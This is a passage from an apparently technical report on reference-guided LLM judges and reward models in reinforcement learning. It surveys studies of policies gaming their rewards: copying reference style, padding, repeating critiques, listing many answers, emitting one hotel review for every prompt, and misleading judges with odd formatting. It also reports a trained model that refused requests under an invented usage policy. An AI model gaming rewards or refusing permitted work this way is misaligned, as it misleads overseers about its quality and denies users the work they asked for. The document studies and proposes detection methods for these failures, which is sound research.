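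correctness = (0.96 + 0.84)/2 − (0.22 + 0.06)/2 = 0.90 − 0.14 = 0.76

resemblance = (0.96 + 0.22)/2 − (0.84 + 0.06)/2 = 0.59 − 0.45 = 0.14

For prompt B, the same calculation gives 0.79 for correctness and 0.02 for resemblance. Prompt B is better on both counts.

An ordinary test could easily favour prompt A, because in a typical collection of marked answers, the correct ones are often worded more like the reference than the wrong ones. In the extreme case, every correct answer would be worded like the reference and every wrong answer would be worded differently. Prompt A would then separate right from wrong by 0.96 − 0.06 = 0.90, and prompt B by 0.93 − 0.12 = 0.81. Prompt A's lead would come entirely from resemblance, because its 0.90 is the sum of the two effects, 0.76 and 0.14.

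The averages can hide differences that matter in training. When all the rollouts for a question are correct, the relevant gap is between correct answers in close and far wording, which is 0.12 for prompt A and 0.02 for prompt B. When all the rollouts are wrong, the relevant gap is between wrong answers in close and far wording, which is 0.16 for prompt A and 0.02 for prompt B. The developer should also count the questions on which a wrong answer in close wording scores higher than a correct one in far wording, because on those questions the judge would reward the policy for getting the answer wrong.

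Even prompt B's gap of 0.02 could be harmful, because GRPO can magnify a small score difference between equally correct rollouts, so it matters whether the gap is consistent. Suppose prompt B scores the two correct answers differently on 40 of the 200 questions. If the close answer scores higher on 22 of those 40, the result is compatible with chance, but if it scores higher on 38, the judge consistently favors the close answer.

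The number of questions limits how small an effect the test can detect. The developer should calculate the gap between the two correct answers for each question, then average the gaps. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error with 200 questions is 0.3/√200, or about 0.02. Prompt A's average gap of 0.12 would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, while an average gap of 0.02 would be too small to distinguish from zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 900 questions with the same standard deviation.

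The judge may score close answers above far ones because they are clearer, not because they resemble the reference, since references are usually well written and close answers share their wording. To check this, the developer can rewrite each reference in the style of the far answers without changing its content, then have the judge score the same answers again. The gap should shift in favour of the far answers if the judge is rewarding resemblance, and stay the same if it is rewarding the original wording itself.

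Suppose that, under prompt A, the correct answers in the original style now score 0.88 and those in the other style 0.93. The advantage of the original style has gone from 0.12 to −0.05. Let q be the judge's preference for the original style whatever the reference looks like, and r its preference for whichever style matches the reference. If the two preferences simply add up, and r is equally strong for both references, then:

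q + r = 0.12

q − r = −0.05

This gives q = 0.035 and r = 0.085, so about 70% of the original gap would come from resemblance to the reference. The rest would come from the judge's preference for the original style, regardless of the reference.

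## What models trained with reference-guided judges have shown

Even if tests show that a judge favours answers worded like the reference, it takes a training run to find out whether the policy learns to write them. Several groups have trained models by comparing the models' answers with references, and most report good results. But they didn't measure how closely the trained models' answers matched the references, so their results are only indirect evidence about copying.

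### A model that judged its own answers

Shi and colleagues used their RefEval prompt to train models as well as to test judges. They took 60,000 instructions from UltraFeedback, a widely used open collection, and had DeepSeek-V3 write a reference for each, for about $40 in total. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had fine-tuned on the Tulu 3 collection.

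They first fine-tuned each model on the DeepSeek-V3 references. The fine-tuned model then wrote five answers to every instruction and judged them in pairs, with the reference included in its prompt. This took ten comparisons per instruction, or 600,000 in all. For each instruction, the answers with the best and worst average results became a training pair for DPO, which ran for one epoch.

To find out what the reference contributed, they repeated the DPO stage with other ways of picking the best and worst answers, including ROUGE, BERTScore (which matches words by similarity of meaning), the same model judging without a reference, and ArmoRM, a reward model that uses no references. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks where a GPT-4 model compares the trained model's answers with GPT-4's. The AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for answer length.

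| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Then DPO with a reference-free judge | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
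| Then DPO with RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Even ROUGE improved all four scores here, although it had made the summaries in Paulus and colleagues' experiments much worse. The difference may be that ROUGE was only used here to choose among five complete answers from a fluent model. Stiennon and colleagues also found that light selection for ROUGE helped a little, but stronger selection did harm.

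Most of the improvement in the DPO stage did not depend on the judge having a reference. For Llama, training with the reference-free judge added 13.6 points on AlpacaEval and 11.6 on Arena-Hard. Giving the judge a reference added another 5.6 and 4.9 points. For Qwen, the reference added 4.9 points on AlpacaEval and 2.3 on Arena-Hard, though the Arena-Hard gain is within the margin of error.

Shi and colleagues found that giving the judge a reference substantially benefited both models on coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, the benefit was considerable for Llama but smaller for Qwen. This pattern fits somewhat better with the judge using the reference to check facts than with it rewarding resemblance, since a reference can settle whether a calculation is right but not whether a poem is good.

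They also repeated the Llama experiment with references from GPT-4o mini, a weaker model than DeepSeek-V3.

| Training | DeepSeek-V3 references: AlpacaEval | DeepSeek-V3 references: Arena-Hard | GPT-4o mini references: AlpacaEval | GPT-4o mini references: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 28.7 | 40.7 |
| Then DPO with a reference-free judge | 67.5 | 53.8 | 42.6 | 41.7 |
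| Then DPO with RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 44.4 | 58.3 |

RefEval again beat the reference-free judge, by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. With RefEval, using the weaker references barely lowered the score on Arena-Hard, which has more coding and mathematics, but lowered it by 28.7 points on AlpacaEval, which has more open-ended requests. Most of that 28.7-point drop was already present after fine-tuning, before any judge was used. As in BLEUBERI, the scores can't show whether the model learned to give better answers or only picked up a style that the benchmark's judge rates highly.

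### Why the scores don't settle the question

The policy had little opportunity to exploit the judge because the judging happened in one offline round. The judge evaluated nothing the policy wrote after DPO began, so its slight preferences couldn't keep shaping the policy's outputs, as they could in a GRPO run.

The policy had also been fine-tuned on the references beforehand, so its five answers to an instruction probably all sounded somewhat like DeepSeek-V3. That would leave the judge fewer differences in style to reward. A model whose answers are less like the references at the start might learn more of their style from the same judge.

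The benchmarks have a weakness too, because their judges have biases. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) rewarded a policy only for resembling a stronger "teacher" model. They trained a second network, alongside the policy, to distinguish the policy's answers from the teacher's, and rewarded the policy for answers that this network classified as the teacher's. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached scores comparable to the teacher's on a set of chat prompts graded by GPT-4o. This may be a real improvement, since resembling a strong model can include being right as often as it is, but a high score from a judge doesn't rule out copying.

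Shi and colleagues don't report how much their models' answers overlap with the references. Their experiment would suit this measurement because the model trained with RefEval and the one trained with the reference-free judge started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same instructions. If the RefEval model's answers to new prompts were closer to DeepSeek-V3's answers than the other model's were, but no more accurate, the judge's use of references would be the likely cause.

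### Echo-N1 and the delay in reward hacking

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B to be an empathetic companion chatbot, scoring new rollouts throughout the run. There is no single right way to show empathy, so their judge gave each reply a point only if it was better than a reference reply from Gemini 2.5 Pro. An exact copy of the reference should therefore earn nothing.

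They tested how much a reference helps with a different scorer, WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model that gives each response a single number. One run used that number as the reward, and another used WorldPM's estimate of the probability that the response was better than a fixed reference. Reward hacking began after about 3,000 samples without the reference and about 4,000 with it.

Zhang and colleagues identified the hacking from the training curves, where the reward and the length of the responses shot up together. In the data they had used to fine-tune WorldPM, the better answers were usually longer, and WorldPM had come to favour length regardless of content. The reference therefore delayed padding. The experiment did not look for copying, and its reward may not have been able to cause any. A reward model of this kind usually turns two scores into a probability like this:

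probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − s_ref)))

Here s is the score of the policy's response and s_ref is the score of the reference. If they used this formula, the reference affected the reward only through its score, and the policy gained nothing by imitating its wording. The formula would also explain the delay, because padding adds less and less reward as the response's score rises above the reference's. A response that scores 1 point above the reference gets 0.73, one 3 points above gets 0.95, and one 5 points above gets 0.99. But a longer response still gets slightly more reward, so the policy would eventually learn to pad.

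Replacing the probability with a plain win or loss also delayed the hacking. Once every rollout for a prompt beats the reference, longer rollouts earn no extra reward, but the policy also learns nothing more from that prompt. *Writing-RL* (2025), which rewards a policy for writing long texts that are better than a reference, reports that weak references soon stopped improving the policy because they were too easy to beat, while very strong ones were so hard to beat early on that training became unstable.

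Zhang and colleagues saw the reward rise steadily, without a sudden jump, when they trained with their own judge, which reads the reply and the reference together. This is good evidence against the kind of padding that WorldPM encouraged. It is weaker evidence against copying, because a policy that gradually picked up the references' style could produce the same smooth curve.

The clearest case of style displacing content in *Echo-N1* came from a separate reward for sounding human. Zhang and colleagues trained one judge to decide from a reply alone whether a person or a machine had written it, and another that also saw the conversation. The first was slightly more accurate on ordinary test examples (90.8% against 89.5%) and far more accurate on difficult ones (90.6% against 31.3%). But a policy trained with the first judge learned to sound natural while ignoring the logic of the conversation,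 and only the second judge was usable for training. The reward was for resembling human writing in general, so this isn't reference mimicry, but it shows that a judge can do well on a fixed test and still teach a policy surface style.

### POLAR, a reward built on resemblance

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward on resemblance to a reference answer. Its reward model, POLAR, takes a prompt, a reference and a candidate answer and outputs a number. POLAR is a learned metric, since it has no written instructions about how to judge.

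POLAR's training had two stages. In the first, two language models from a pool of 184 continued the same piece of text. One wrote two continuations and the other wrote one, and POLAR learned to score a pair from the same model above a pair from different models. This stage used no labels for right or wrong answers. In the second stage, people ranked three answers to each of about 150,000 prompts. The best answer served as the reference, and POLAR learned to score the second-best above the worst.

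Two examples in the paper show that the finished reward model still gave a lot of credit for resemblance to the reference. In the first, a user asks how many r's are in "strawberry", and the reference is one short sentence saying there are 3. Four of the candidate answers happen to fit the four-answer test from the previous section.

| | Same sentence as the reference | Spells out the letters first |
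|---|---|---|
| Correct (3) | 0.690 | −6.476 |
| Wrong (2) | −9.523 | −10.937 |

By the calculation in that section, the effect of correctness is 7.3 points and the effect of resemblance is 4.3. The wrong answer in the reference's words scores below both correct answers, as it should. But the correct answer that spells out the letters scores 7.2 points less than the exact copy, and only 3.0 points more than the wrong near-copy. Some of the 7.2-point gap may be a penalty for unnecessary length, because another correct answer, reworded but just as short, scored −1.341. In a group of correct answers like these, the policy would learn to prefer the reference's sentence.

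The task in the second example is to summarise the first *Dune* novel in one short, witty sentence. A good summary worded completely differently from the reference scored −6.918. A near-copy of the reference that replaced the story's spice and sandworms with magic and dark wizards scored −7.711, only 0.8 lower. The near-copy also beat a summary that lacked wit (−8.648) and a witty one that was too long (−8.429). These examples support Dou and colleagues' claim that POLAR considers more than similarity, but the second also shows that an answer with invented facts can beat more accurate ones by staying close to the reference.

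They then trained four models with POLAR as the reward, using 1.25 million prompts and references from GPT-4o, o1 and two DeepSeek models. They used PPO, which predates GRPO and compares each reward with a prediction from a second network instead of a group average. For three of the models, they also tried fine-tuning directly on the same references. The table shows results for the larger, 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR.

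| Model | Training | AlpacaEval | Mathematics | Average of 20 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | None | 51.8 | 83.1 | 56.5 |
| | Fine-tuning | 57.4 | 80.4 | 56.4 |
| | POLAR reward | 68.7 | 85.2 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 37.0 | 83.5 | 55.0 |
| | Fine-tuning | 56.4 | 80.1 | 54.7 |
| | POLAR reward | 61.9 | 84.7 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 37.3 | 89.4 | 64.5 |
| | Fine-tuning | 75.5 | 87.9 | 65.8 |
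| | POLAR reward | 78.9 | 90.4 | 70.5 |

The mathematics scores are an independent check of correctness. They fell in all three models after fine-tuning and rose in all three after training with POLAR. Learning the references' style would not by itself make a model better at mathematics, so the policies must have learned more than style. The fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, also improved in mathematics, but its score on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, fell from 60.7 to 50.7.

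Imitation alone can also raise a model's score on a judged benchmark. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on the references doubled its AlpacaEval score, while its mathematics got slightly worse. The POLAR reward raised AlpacaEval only 3.4 points further. Some of POLAR's gain on AlpacaEval could therefore come from resembling the references, alongside the real gain in correctness. Dou and colleagues describe no copying or reward hacking by the trained models, but they don't report how closely the models' answers matched the references.

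POLAR's first training stage, which taught it to tell models apart, made it a better reward. Without that stage, the larger version predicted human preferences just as well (76.5% against 76.3%), but InternLM3-8B averaged 60.8 after training with it, compared with 63.2 when the stage was included. A reward can benefit from being sensitive to which model wrote an answer, presumably because better models also write recognisably different answers.

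### Whether language-model judges repeat the ROUGE pattern

A brief search found no study that directly measured copying in this setting, though one may exist. Such a study would track how closely the policy's wording, length or layout matches the references while a language model supplies the reward. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studies copying by models trained with reinforcement learning, but those models copy from passages in their prompts, so the results may not carry over to hidden references.

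The evidence is better on whether reward can rise while quality falls, as it did with ROUGE. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques of answers and rewarding it for matching human-written critiques. A prompted language model computed the similarity. When the reward was recall, the trained model wrote far too many critiques, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

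The developers then tried F1, which, unlike recall, penalises extra critiques. Late in a longer run, the policy began repeating identical critiques, and its similarity reward rose while a separate outcome reward fell. The developers then told the similarity judge to check for repetition first. In both cases the policy got more matches without writing more like the people it was supposed to match, as also happened with ROUGE.

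A judge that grades correctness can fail too. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a run on school mathematics problems in which a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge saw the true answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The judge's scores rose sharply, while accuracy on new problems peaked early. The policy had learned to mislead the judge with odd formatting, not by copying the reference. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this behavior.

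*Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* warns of a similar problem: weaker judges may accept wrong answers if they are very long. When the reference is short, a policy that exploits this produces answers less like the reference.

A better scorer can avoid at least some of the damage. Li and colleagues, whose models got lower ratings from GPT-4 after training on ROUGE-L, also trained models with PrefBERT, a small learned metric. A language-model judge rated the PrefBERT-trained models well above the ROUGE-trained ones. It also rated them about as good as or better than a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, though they had only 1.5 and 3 billion.

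Training against a language-model judge can therefore raise reward while lowering quality, as happened with ROUGE, especially when the judge is weak or the reward is for similarity. But the documented failures involve padding, repetition and odd formatting, not answers that grow more like the references. Copying would be harder to notice because the answers could stay fluent and benchmark scores could keep rising, as the scores did when Dou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on its references.

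## High scores from answers that ignore the reference

A policy can also earn high scores from a reference-based reward with answers that have little to do with the reference. The reward rises just as it would if the policy were copying, so a developer can't distinguish the two failures from the reward curve. The difference matters because pulling the policy towards the references' wording can fix this failure but would make copying worse.

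### The same hotel review for a third of the test set

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found an extreme case, described in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. After ordinary likelihood training, they trained small translation networks further on one of six metrics at a time, using a method called minimum risk training. One metric was BLEU, and the other five (BERTScore, BARTScore, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE) use a pretrained language model to compare the translation with the reference.

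In minimum risk training, the policy proposes several candidate translations of a sentence and the metric scores each against the reference. A candidate's risk is the amount by which it falls short, for example 1 minus its score. Training lowers the expected risk:

expected risk = sum over candidates of (probability × risk)

Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The expected risk is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.31, and training lowers it by moving probability from the first candidate towards the third. As in GRPO, a candidate becomes more likely if it scores better than the average of the alternatives. Yan and colleagues used 12 candidates per sentence, found with beam search, which looks for the most probable translations instead of sampling at random.

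When a network was trained on BLEURT to translate English to German, its BLEURT score rose by 15% and its BLEU score fell to zero. It translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences as the same short hotel review, which praises the hotel's location and staff and garbles the German word for "helpful". Another 386 translations differed from that review by one capital letter, so the two versions made up 36% of the output.

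BLEURT scored this review 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against a sentence wishing the reader sunshine. A policy that has learned to produce such an answer can score highly regardless of the sentence it is supposed to translate.

The version of the network that Yan and colleagues analysed had the highest BLEURT score, but it had collapsed. Earlier in the run, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE had all improved, though BLEU and BERTScore had slipped. A developer who keeps the version with the highest reward may therefore keep the worst one. The damage also depended on the language. Training on BLEURT cut BLEU by 97% for English to Chinese and 51% for English to Finnish, but by at most about 7% for the three directions into English.

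### Why the metrics accepted these answers, and what helped

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review to the training data. The English–German collection contains many hotel reviews that say nearly the same thing, so the network could already produce such sentences easily. BLEURT was trained partly on data from translation collections, with many artificial examples added, and Yan and colleagues suggest that this made it score the same sentences too highly. They did not test this by retraining BLEURT on different data.

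They have a different explanation for BARTScore, which rates a translation by the probability a language model assigns to the text. They think this favours text that is easy to generate. The German-to-English network trained on it often just repeated the word "Mallorca!". The two most common versions, which differed in the number of repetitions, appeared 141 and 137 times. BLEU fell by at least 98% in five of the six translation directions. When they used only the recall part of BARTScore, the policy could add a certain ending to a correct translation without lowering its score.

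They fixed the BLEURT training in two ways, both tested on English to German. One was adding the likelihood loss, which depends on every word of the reference, so a model can't do well on it by producing the hotel review. With a weight of 0.4 or 0.6 on the BLEURT part, BLEU and BERTScore held steady while the learned metrics improved. Paulus and colleagues had fixed their ROUGE-trained summaries in the same way.

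The other repair was to combine BLEURT with a second metric. Adding BERTScore, which compares individual words, stopped the repeated sentences. Adding COMET also stopped them, even though it scores whole sentences as BLEURT does, so the benefit came at least partly from combining metrics with different weaknesses. Nobody rated the repaired translations by hand, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a flaw shared by all the metrics.

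*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that many language-model judges, including leading commercial models, accepted answers with no content even when given a reference answer. A modern judge would probably still notice a hotel review in the wrong place.

### Answers that cover everything

A policy can also score well without knowing the answer by giving so many answers that one of them matches. In the coat problem, it could reply "$70, $75, $80, $85 or $100". This list contains the reference answer, $75, so its recall is 1, and it would get the maximum score under a reward based on recall alone. Its precision is 1/5, which lowers its F1 to 1/3.

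Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) saw this in *MaskSearch* when they trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. When the reward was recall of the reference's words, the model padded its answers with irrelevant text. A length penalty made the answers much shorter, but the model then listed several possible answers within the limit. The formula left plenty of room for this because the penalty was zero until the answer was eight times as long as the reference. It then rose by 0.2 with each further doubling, up to a maximum of 0.8. With a two-word reference, the model could write 16 words without penalty.

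They then had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge whether the answer agreed with the reference. This reward beat plain recall by 34.7 points and the penalised version by 19.5. A Qwen judge of the same size also did the evaluation, so some of the gain may come from training the model to satisfy a similar judge.

A judge doesn't always prevent the problem. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer medical questions with a ranked list. A judge checked whether each item meant the same as the reference answer, and the reward was higher when the first match was nearer the top. When they simplified the judge's prompt, the model learned to write vague answers or to group several answers into one item. The judge rewarded these answers in training, but the ranking score in the evaluation was only 26.2, compared with 48.7 when they used the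 fuller prompt.

The critique-writing model in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, described earlier, also learned to cover everything, first by writing too many critiques under a recall reward and later by repeating them under F1. A test before training had not revealed the first problem. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled as correct or not, with Gemini 2.5 Pro comparing all the points made, recall gave the right verdict 94% of the time and F1 86%. The models that wrote those critiques had not yet learned to exploit recall.

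Repeating a matching critique can inflate F1 if the scorer counts every copy as a match. A response with one critique that matches the reference and one that doesn't has a precision of 1/2. Adding three copies of the matching critique would raise that to 4/5.

In Lian, Zhang and colleagues' *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), the loophole was in how the metric handled synonyms. The model names the emotions of a person in a video, and the reward is an F1 score against a list of reference labels. Before counting, the metric merges synonyms such as "happy" and "joyful", so that the model doesn't lose marks for its choice of word. Extra synonyms therefore don't lower precision, but each extra word is another chance to match a reference label, so the model learned to list many emotion words.

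The problem also occurs with images. In *VLM-R1* (2025), a model rewarded for matching the reference boxes around objects drew far too many boxes until the developers added a reward term that discouraged this.

### What length penalties cost

Lian and colleagues tried three penalties for answers with more labels than the reference. Each penalty multiplies the reward by a factor, which the table shows for an answer with six labels and a reference with three. In the formulas, n is the number of labels in the answer and m is the number in the reference.

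| Penalty | Multiplier for 6 labels against 3 | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 |
| log m / log n | 0.61 | 68.05 |
| m / n | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| 1 / (n − m + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong answers and lowered the score only slightly, though the reward got worse during training with the strictest one. The slightly higher score without a penalty doesn't show that the labels were better, because the score comes from the metric with the loophole. When the reference has only one label, log m is 0, so a single extra label removes the whole reward under the logarithmic penalty, even though that penalty looks the mildest.

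Too strict a penalty also removes useful answers. In one of Taveekitworachai and colleagues' experiments, any list that contained the reference answer earned full reward, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model ended up writing about 808 items per list. They think some of this came from repetition and a failure to stop. They then took away 30% of the reward for each item after the first, so a list of five earned nothing. The average list shrank to 1.35 items, and the share of lists containing the right answer fell from 59.8% to 26.7%. Before any of this training, the model's lists averaged about three items and 38.7% contained the right answer, so the penalty discouraged reasonable alternatives as well as padding.

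Very short answers need different treatment. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for transcribing pages that cuts the credit for content if the transcription is repetitive or its length is far from the reference's. The reward also subtracts a separate penalty for overlong outputs, but not for short ones, because a transcription of half the page could then get a lower reward than an empty output.

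Penalties based on the reference's length can encourage the policy to copy that length. If the references are shorter than a good answer needs to be, the policy will learn to write answers that are too short.

### Telling these failures from copying

The table shows how each failure should affect answers to prompts outside the training set. Yan and colleagues measured how far similarity collapsed for the hotel review, and several groups measured how much padding lengthened answers. The other entries are inferences from how each failure works. "Similarity" here means shared words, measured with a formula that is not part of the reward. BLEURT would have rated the hotel review as similar to almost anything.

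| What the policy does | Length | Variety across prompts | Similarity to the right reference | Similarity to a random reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the references' style | Moves towards the references' length | Phrasing and layout become more alike, but content still differs | Rises | Also rises, because the references share a style |
| Gives one answer to every prompt | Stays the same whatever the prompt | Almost none | Falls to about the level of a random reference | Low |
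| Covers everything | Grows well beyond the references' length | Remains, if the listed answers depend on the question | Recall rises, precision falls | Recall may rise slightly because the answer has more words, precision stays low |
| Gives answers without content | Usually very short | Almost none | Close to zero | Close to zero |

Similarity to the right reference distinguishes copying from giving every prompt the same answer or an empty one, because only copying raises it of the three. Padding also raises recall, so separating it from copying requires checking precision and length too. Comparing similarity to the right reference with similarity to a random one helps show whether a policy has learned the references' general style or something specific to each prompt. The next section explains how to make this comparison.

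Variety has to be measured across prompts. Developers often track entropy, which measures how much a policy's outputs vary for the same prompt. But a policy can vary its answers to each prompt and still give answers that would fit any other prompt equally well. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call this template collapse in *RAGEN-2*, where they studied it in the reasoning that models write during multi-step tasks.

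The test calculates the probability the policy assigns to each piece of reasoning after every prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the prompt it was written for, that prompt should usually give the highest probability. If it doesn't, that prompt will come first only by chance, or 1.56% of the time with 64 prompts. A related measure had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative.

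A low result on this test shows that the outputs ignore the prompt, but it doesn't show why. Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to rewards that barely differ between rollouts, which lets the KL penalty and similar terms dominate the updates. A developer who gets a low result can also test the scorer by scoring the most common outputs against unrelated references. If the scores stay high, as they did for the hotel review, the scorer is faulty.

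Reading the answers side by side would catch the crudest cases. A random sample of 20 translations from Yan and colleagues' BLEURT-trained network would have contained about seven copies of the hotel review. Copied style is harder to spot this way because each answer can look like a good response to its own prompt.

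## Measuring copying during a training run

A developer can look for copying during a run by saving the policy at intervals and testing each saved version on prompts kept out of training. The developer can plot correctness beside the reward, log how closely answers resemble their references, compare the answers with the wrong references, and reword answers from late in the run to see how much reward they lose. These methods come mostly from 2026 studies of other kinds of reward, none of which measured resemblance to a reference answer.

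The table shows an invented run with 500 held-out prompts. "Reward" is the judge's average score from 0 to 1, and "overlap" is the word-level F1 score used for the coat problem.

| Step | Reward | Correct | Overlap with own reference | Overlap with shuffled references | Length relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 52% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 58% | 0.22 | 0.11 | 1.4 |
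| 400 | 0.76 | 59% | 0.26 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| 600 | 0.80 | 58% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 1.1 |

### Correctness beside the reward

The developer should choose the held-out prompts and the independent correctness check before training starts. For questions with one right answer, a program can compare the model's final answer with the reference's. Someone should check the reference answers by hand, since some may be wrong. Step 0 should be the model as it enters reinforcement learning, after any fine-tuning on the references. Every version of the model should answer with the same sampling settings.

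Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, calls this kind of check a hidden anchor. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered GSM8K school maths problems, judged its own answers without a reference, and was then trained with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. A program compared the final answers with the known ones, but neither the judge nor the training used the result. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. In a control run that rewarded exact matches instead of the judge's approval, the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed.

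Accuracy was so low because Zhou had told the policy to answer in a fixed format with its reasoning switched off. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can be no larger than the share of answers that are wrong, so low accuracy made a large gap possible. When the policy could reason first, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was only 0.09. A policy that is usually right could therefore copy its references' style in every answer and still show almost no gap.

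In the invented run, reward rises by 0.10 after step 200 while accuracy stays level. The rise could come from copying, another kind of reward hacking, or a real improvement that the check doesn't measure, such as clearer explanations. A small gain in accuracy could also go undetected, because with 500 prompts each percentage has a margin of error of about 4 points.

It helps to plot the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers separately. In Zhou's experiment, the original judge accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 91% after. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and find that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of answers. They recommend measuring a judge's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

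A developer using a reference-guided judge can also compare the wrong answers the judge accepts with those it rejects. If the accepted answers are closer to their references in wording, the judge may be rewarding resemblance. They may also be closer because they are less wrong, so someone should read a sample.

One clean run doesn't show that a reward is safe. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model and five random seeds, in three runs the judge's pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy, and in the other two it didn't rise.

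### When there is no exact answer to check

For open-ended tasks, a panel of stronger judges can replace the exact match, though the result is less certain. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, from three different developers. The panel graded answers to 300 test prompts every 25 steps but never supplied the reward. It used the same rubrics as the training judge, so any disagreement between them came from how they applied the rubrics.

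Mahmoud and colleagues then took the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint, and calculated what share all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. They ran each setting only once, but larger policies trained with the weaker judge showed a similar rise.

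The panel also compared answers without the rubric, to find faults in the rubric. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria met by including something in the answer.

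The same two comparisons would work for a reference-guided reward. If the panel sees the reference and still rejects answers that the training judge accepts, the problem is probably the training judge. If the panel prefers the trained policy only when it sees the reference, comparing answers with the reference may reward the wrong things. The second result is harder to interpret because a panel without the reference may miss factual errors, though giving the panel source material would help.

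A stronger judge can also give bad answers high scores. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring earned high scores from the stronger "gold-standard" judge, which was not used to supply the reward. One Llama model had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. It did this consistently in the roughly 100 answers that the researchers read. It scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge.

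Adding more model judges may not help much, since they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges were worth only about two independent votes. For open-ended tasks, human graders should therefore mark at least a sample of answers from the start and end of the run.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign that needs no panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. In their runs, this difference stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's scores stopped improving. Replacing the rubric with the reference wouldn't give a warning of copying, because a policy that copied its references would make the difference shrink.

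### Overlap, length and layout

The next step is to log how each answer resembles its reference. A program can measure this with little computation, but every measure can change for reasons other than copying.

| What to log | Change expected from copying | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Words shared with the reference | Overlap rises | More answers contain the right content |
| Answer length divided by reference length | Moves towards 1 | A length limit or penalty |
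| Headings, bullet points, tables and number of paragraphs | Match the reference more often | The judge likes that layout whatever the reference looks like |
| First few words | Match the references' usual openings more often | Training amplifies the model's own habit, as with "Certainly!" in BLEUBERI |

An average length ratio can mislead, because answers that are far too long and others that are far too short can average out to a ratio of 1. The developer should also plot the spread of the ratios and check whether prompts with longer references get longer answers. If this tendency strengthens during training, the policy may be learning which questions have long references. If all answers move towards the same length, it has probably learned only the typical reference length.

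The developer should also log resemblance on a fixed sample of training prompts, to check for memorisation.

### Comparison with shuffled references

An answer can overlap with its own prompt's reference in both content and style. To separate the two, the developer can measure the overlap again after pairing each answer with the reference for a different prompt. Because that reference addresses another question, most of what it shares with the answer is style and ordinary vocabulary. Averaging over about 20 random pairings reduces noise.

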